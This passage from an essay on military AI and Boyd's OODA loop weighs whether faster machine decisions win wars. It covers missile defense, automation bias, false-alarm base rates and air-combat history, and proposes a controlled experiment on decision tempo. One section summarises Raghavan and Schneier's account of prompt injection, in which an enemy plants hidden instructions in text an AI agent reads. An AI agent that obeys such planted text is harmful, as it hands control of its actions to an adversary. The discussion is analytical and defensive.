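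Advocates can also point to missile defense, where speed is clearly useful whether or not Boyd was right. White (2026), deputy director of a strategy center at the US Army War College, cites the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome as defenses that can fire automatically. If radar first detects a missile 10 miles away flying at 2,000 feet per second, it arrives in about 26 seconds, so a crew that needs 30 seconds to decide is too late.

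Missile defense, however, requires the defender to fire in time to intercept the missile. The defender doesn't need to confuse the missile or complete more decision cycles than the people who launched it. Once the system is fast enough, further speed brings smaller gains, such as the chance of a second shot. Missile defense is therefore good evidence for automating urgent, well-defined tasks, but it gives little reason to automate a campaign plan that a staff has all night to write.

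### Why orientation may be the hard part

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the political scientist Johnson (2022) argues that attempts to speed up the loop neglect the stage Boyd cared about most. In that stage, commanders make sense of a situation through experience, culture and a feeling for what the other side wants. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, so Johnson expects it to do badly when data are scarce or misleading, or when an opponent changes the rules. He contrasts war with the video game StarCraft II and with simulated dogfights, where AI has done well within fixed rules.

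Johnson also doubts that keeping a person in the loop will solve the problem. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. This research finds that people defer to machines more when they are busy, hurried or under stress. A faster tempo creates these conditions, so an officer with the authority to reject a machine's plan may rarely do so.

AI models have become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems since 2022, which makes one part of this case, the flat claim that machines can't cope with novelty, harder to defend. But the lack of data remains a serious problem in some areas. For example, no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war using their nuclear weapons, so designers would have to train and test an AI adviser for such a war on invented examples.

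*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) argues that an AI agent, however clever, can be attacked through what it reads. An agent that searches the internet or reads captured documents may come across text that an enemy wrote for it. The text can contain hidden instructions, and current models can't reliably separate instructions they should follow from material they should only read. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It lets an enemy get inside the agent's loop by supplying what the agent observes, whereas Boyd wanted to get inside an opponent's loop by being faster.

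Raghavan and Schneier write that the speed of the loop "is irrelevant" in that situation. Speed can also do harm, because it leaves less time for verification. They conclude that a designer can make a system any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart system can't check everything it reads, and a smart and secure one has to check slowly. A fast and secure system must have limited abilities, roughly like those of a close-in missile defense.

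Raghavan and Schneier's argument is strongest for AI agents that use open sources. An enemy has fewer ways to deceive a system that reads only its own radar, though they note that stealth and jamming have long fooled radar too. The offices that plan campaigns draw on many kinds of text and images, so they are probably more exposed to deception than a ship's guns.

White worries that two automated militaries could react to each other and escalate after a false alarm. Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way on May 6, 2010, helping to erase roughly a trillion dollars in stock value within minutes. He suggests that commanders decide in advance how confident a system must be before it acts, requiring near certainty in a tense peace and less certainty in open battle.

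A warning system's alarms are less likely to be real when attacks are rare. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99 percent of attacks and 99 percent of harmless objects. In a battle where half of the objects on the screen are attacks, 99 percent of its alarms are real. In a crisis where one object in a thousand is an attack, only about 9 percent are, even though the system and its speed are the same.

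Murray and colleagues point out that deciding slowly is also risky, because a staff that waits for a better understanding may lose its chance to act. The critics argue for matching the speed of a decision to the time available and the harm an error could do, rather than always deciding slowly.

### Is a gun duel the right comparison?

Boyd's explanation of the Sabre depended on pilots having to see each other and maneuver to aim their guns. Stillion assembled a database of more than 1,450 air-to-air victories claimed since 1965. Over that period, pilots moved from guns to heat-seeking missiles that they had to fire from behind the target, and then to missiles they could fire from any direction. In most of the recent victories, pilots fired missiles at targets too far away to see.

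Some of these claims are probably false. Overclaiming could have exaggerated the trend if pilots firing from far away found it harder to tell what they had hit, but it is unlikely to have created so large a change.

Stillion said in a talk reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Constant of Air Combat* that until the mid-1960s the "airplane was the weapon." Pilots now learn where the enemy is mainly from cockpit displays and other aircraft, so the canopy and quick controls in Boyd's example matter much less. Stillion thinks knowing more than the enemy about where everyone is is still as valuable as it was.

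Suppose two jets fly toward each other at 800 feet per second each. One pilot's radar detects other aircraft at 50 nautical miles, and the other pilot's radar only at 30. The pilot with the better radar has about 76 seconds before his opponent can detect him. If AI cuts his decision time from four seconds to one, he gains another three seconds. AI that helped him detect faint targets from farther away could be worth much more than AI that only helped him decide faster.

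Dogfights haven't disappeared. White notes that in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI flew a modified fighter through real maneuvers against human pilots. If missiles run out or stealthy aircraft find each other only at close range, quick maneuvers could again decide the result. But Korea is a poor guide to the value of faster decisions in most air combat, and a worse guide to their value for a headquarters choosing targets.

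### A fair test

Researchers could test the tempo claim by changing how fast one side decides without changing the quality of its decisions. Two teams could fight simulated air campaigns in real time, with the same aircraft, weapons and AI planner. The software would delay one team's plans by a set time. The table gives a possible design.

| What the researchers vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Delay before a plan arrives | 8 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 16 minutes |
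| Share of plans that are sound | 50%, 70%, 90% |
| Opposing team | Novices, experts |

The researchers would randomly assign teams to the resulting 24 combinations. Judges who didn't know the delay would rate each plan using only the information available when the team asked for it. If the enemy then moved before the plan arrived, the researchers would attribute the result to the delay rather than to bad planning. To separate the effects of speed and quality, they would compare teams that had the same share of sound plans but different delays, and teams that had the same delay but different shares of sound plans.

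Fifteen campaigns for each combination would give 360 in all, or 90 at each delay. That is about enough to detect a rise in the win rate from 50 to 70 percent when comparing the shortest delay with the longest. Detecting a rise to only 60 percent would take about four times as many campaigns.

The opposing team should be free to hide, send false signals or refuse battle, and researchers should count every campaign, even those with little fighting. The simulator's log would record both sides' actual losses, which researchers could compare with what each team thought it had destroyed to see whether a faster tempo makes overclaiming worse. They should also record attacks on friendly forces and civilians.

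Boyd predicted more specifically that the slower side becomes confused. The judges could check this by rating the slower team's decisions as each campaign went on. If those decisions got steadily worse as the opponent sped up, that would support his theory in a way the evidence from Korea does not. If winning depended only on beating certain deadlines, the missile-defense explanation would fit better. If speed helped only against novices, training might be a better investment.

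Testing whether militaries should hand over more of the cycle to AI would also require comparing teams that let the AI act on its own with teams that need a person's approval, with the same delay for both. Without that comparison, a win for the faster teams could show that quick plans are useful, but not that people should stop checking them.

A simulator reproduces its designers' assumptions about war, so live exercises would have to follow any simulator tests. In a real war, both sides' computers may record the times of detections, decisions and shots. Historians could eventually match those times with each side's own record of its losses, as they have matched claimed kills with losses for the Sabre's first months in Korea. They would need the enemy's files, and the Soviet files on Korea stayed closed for about 40 years.
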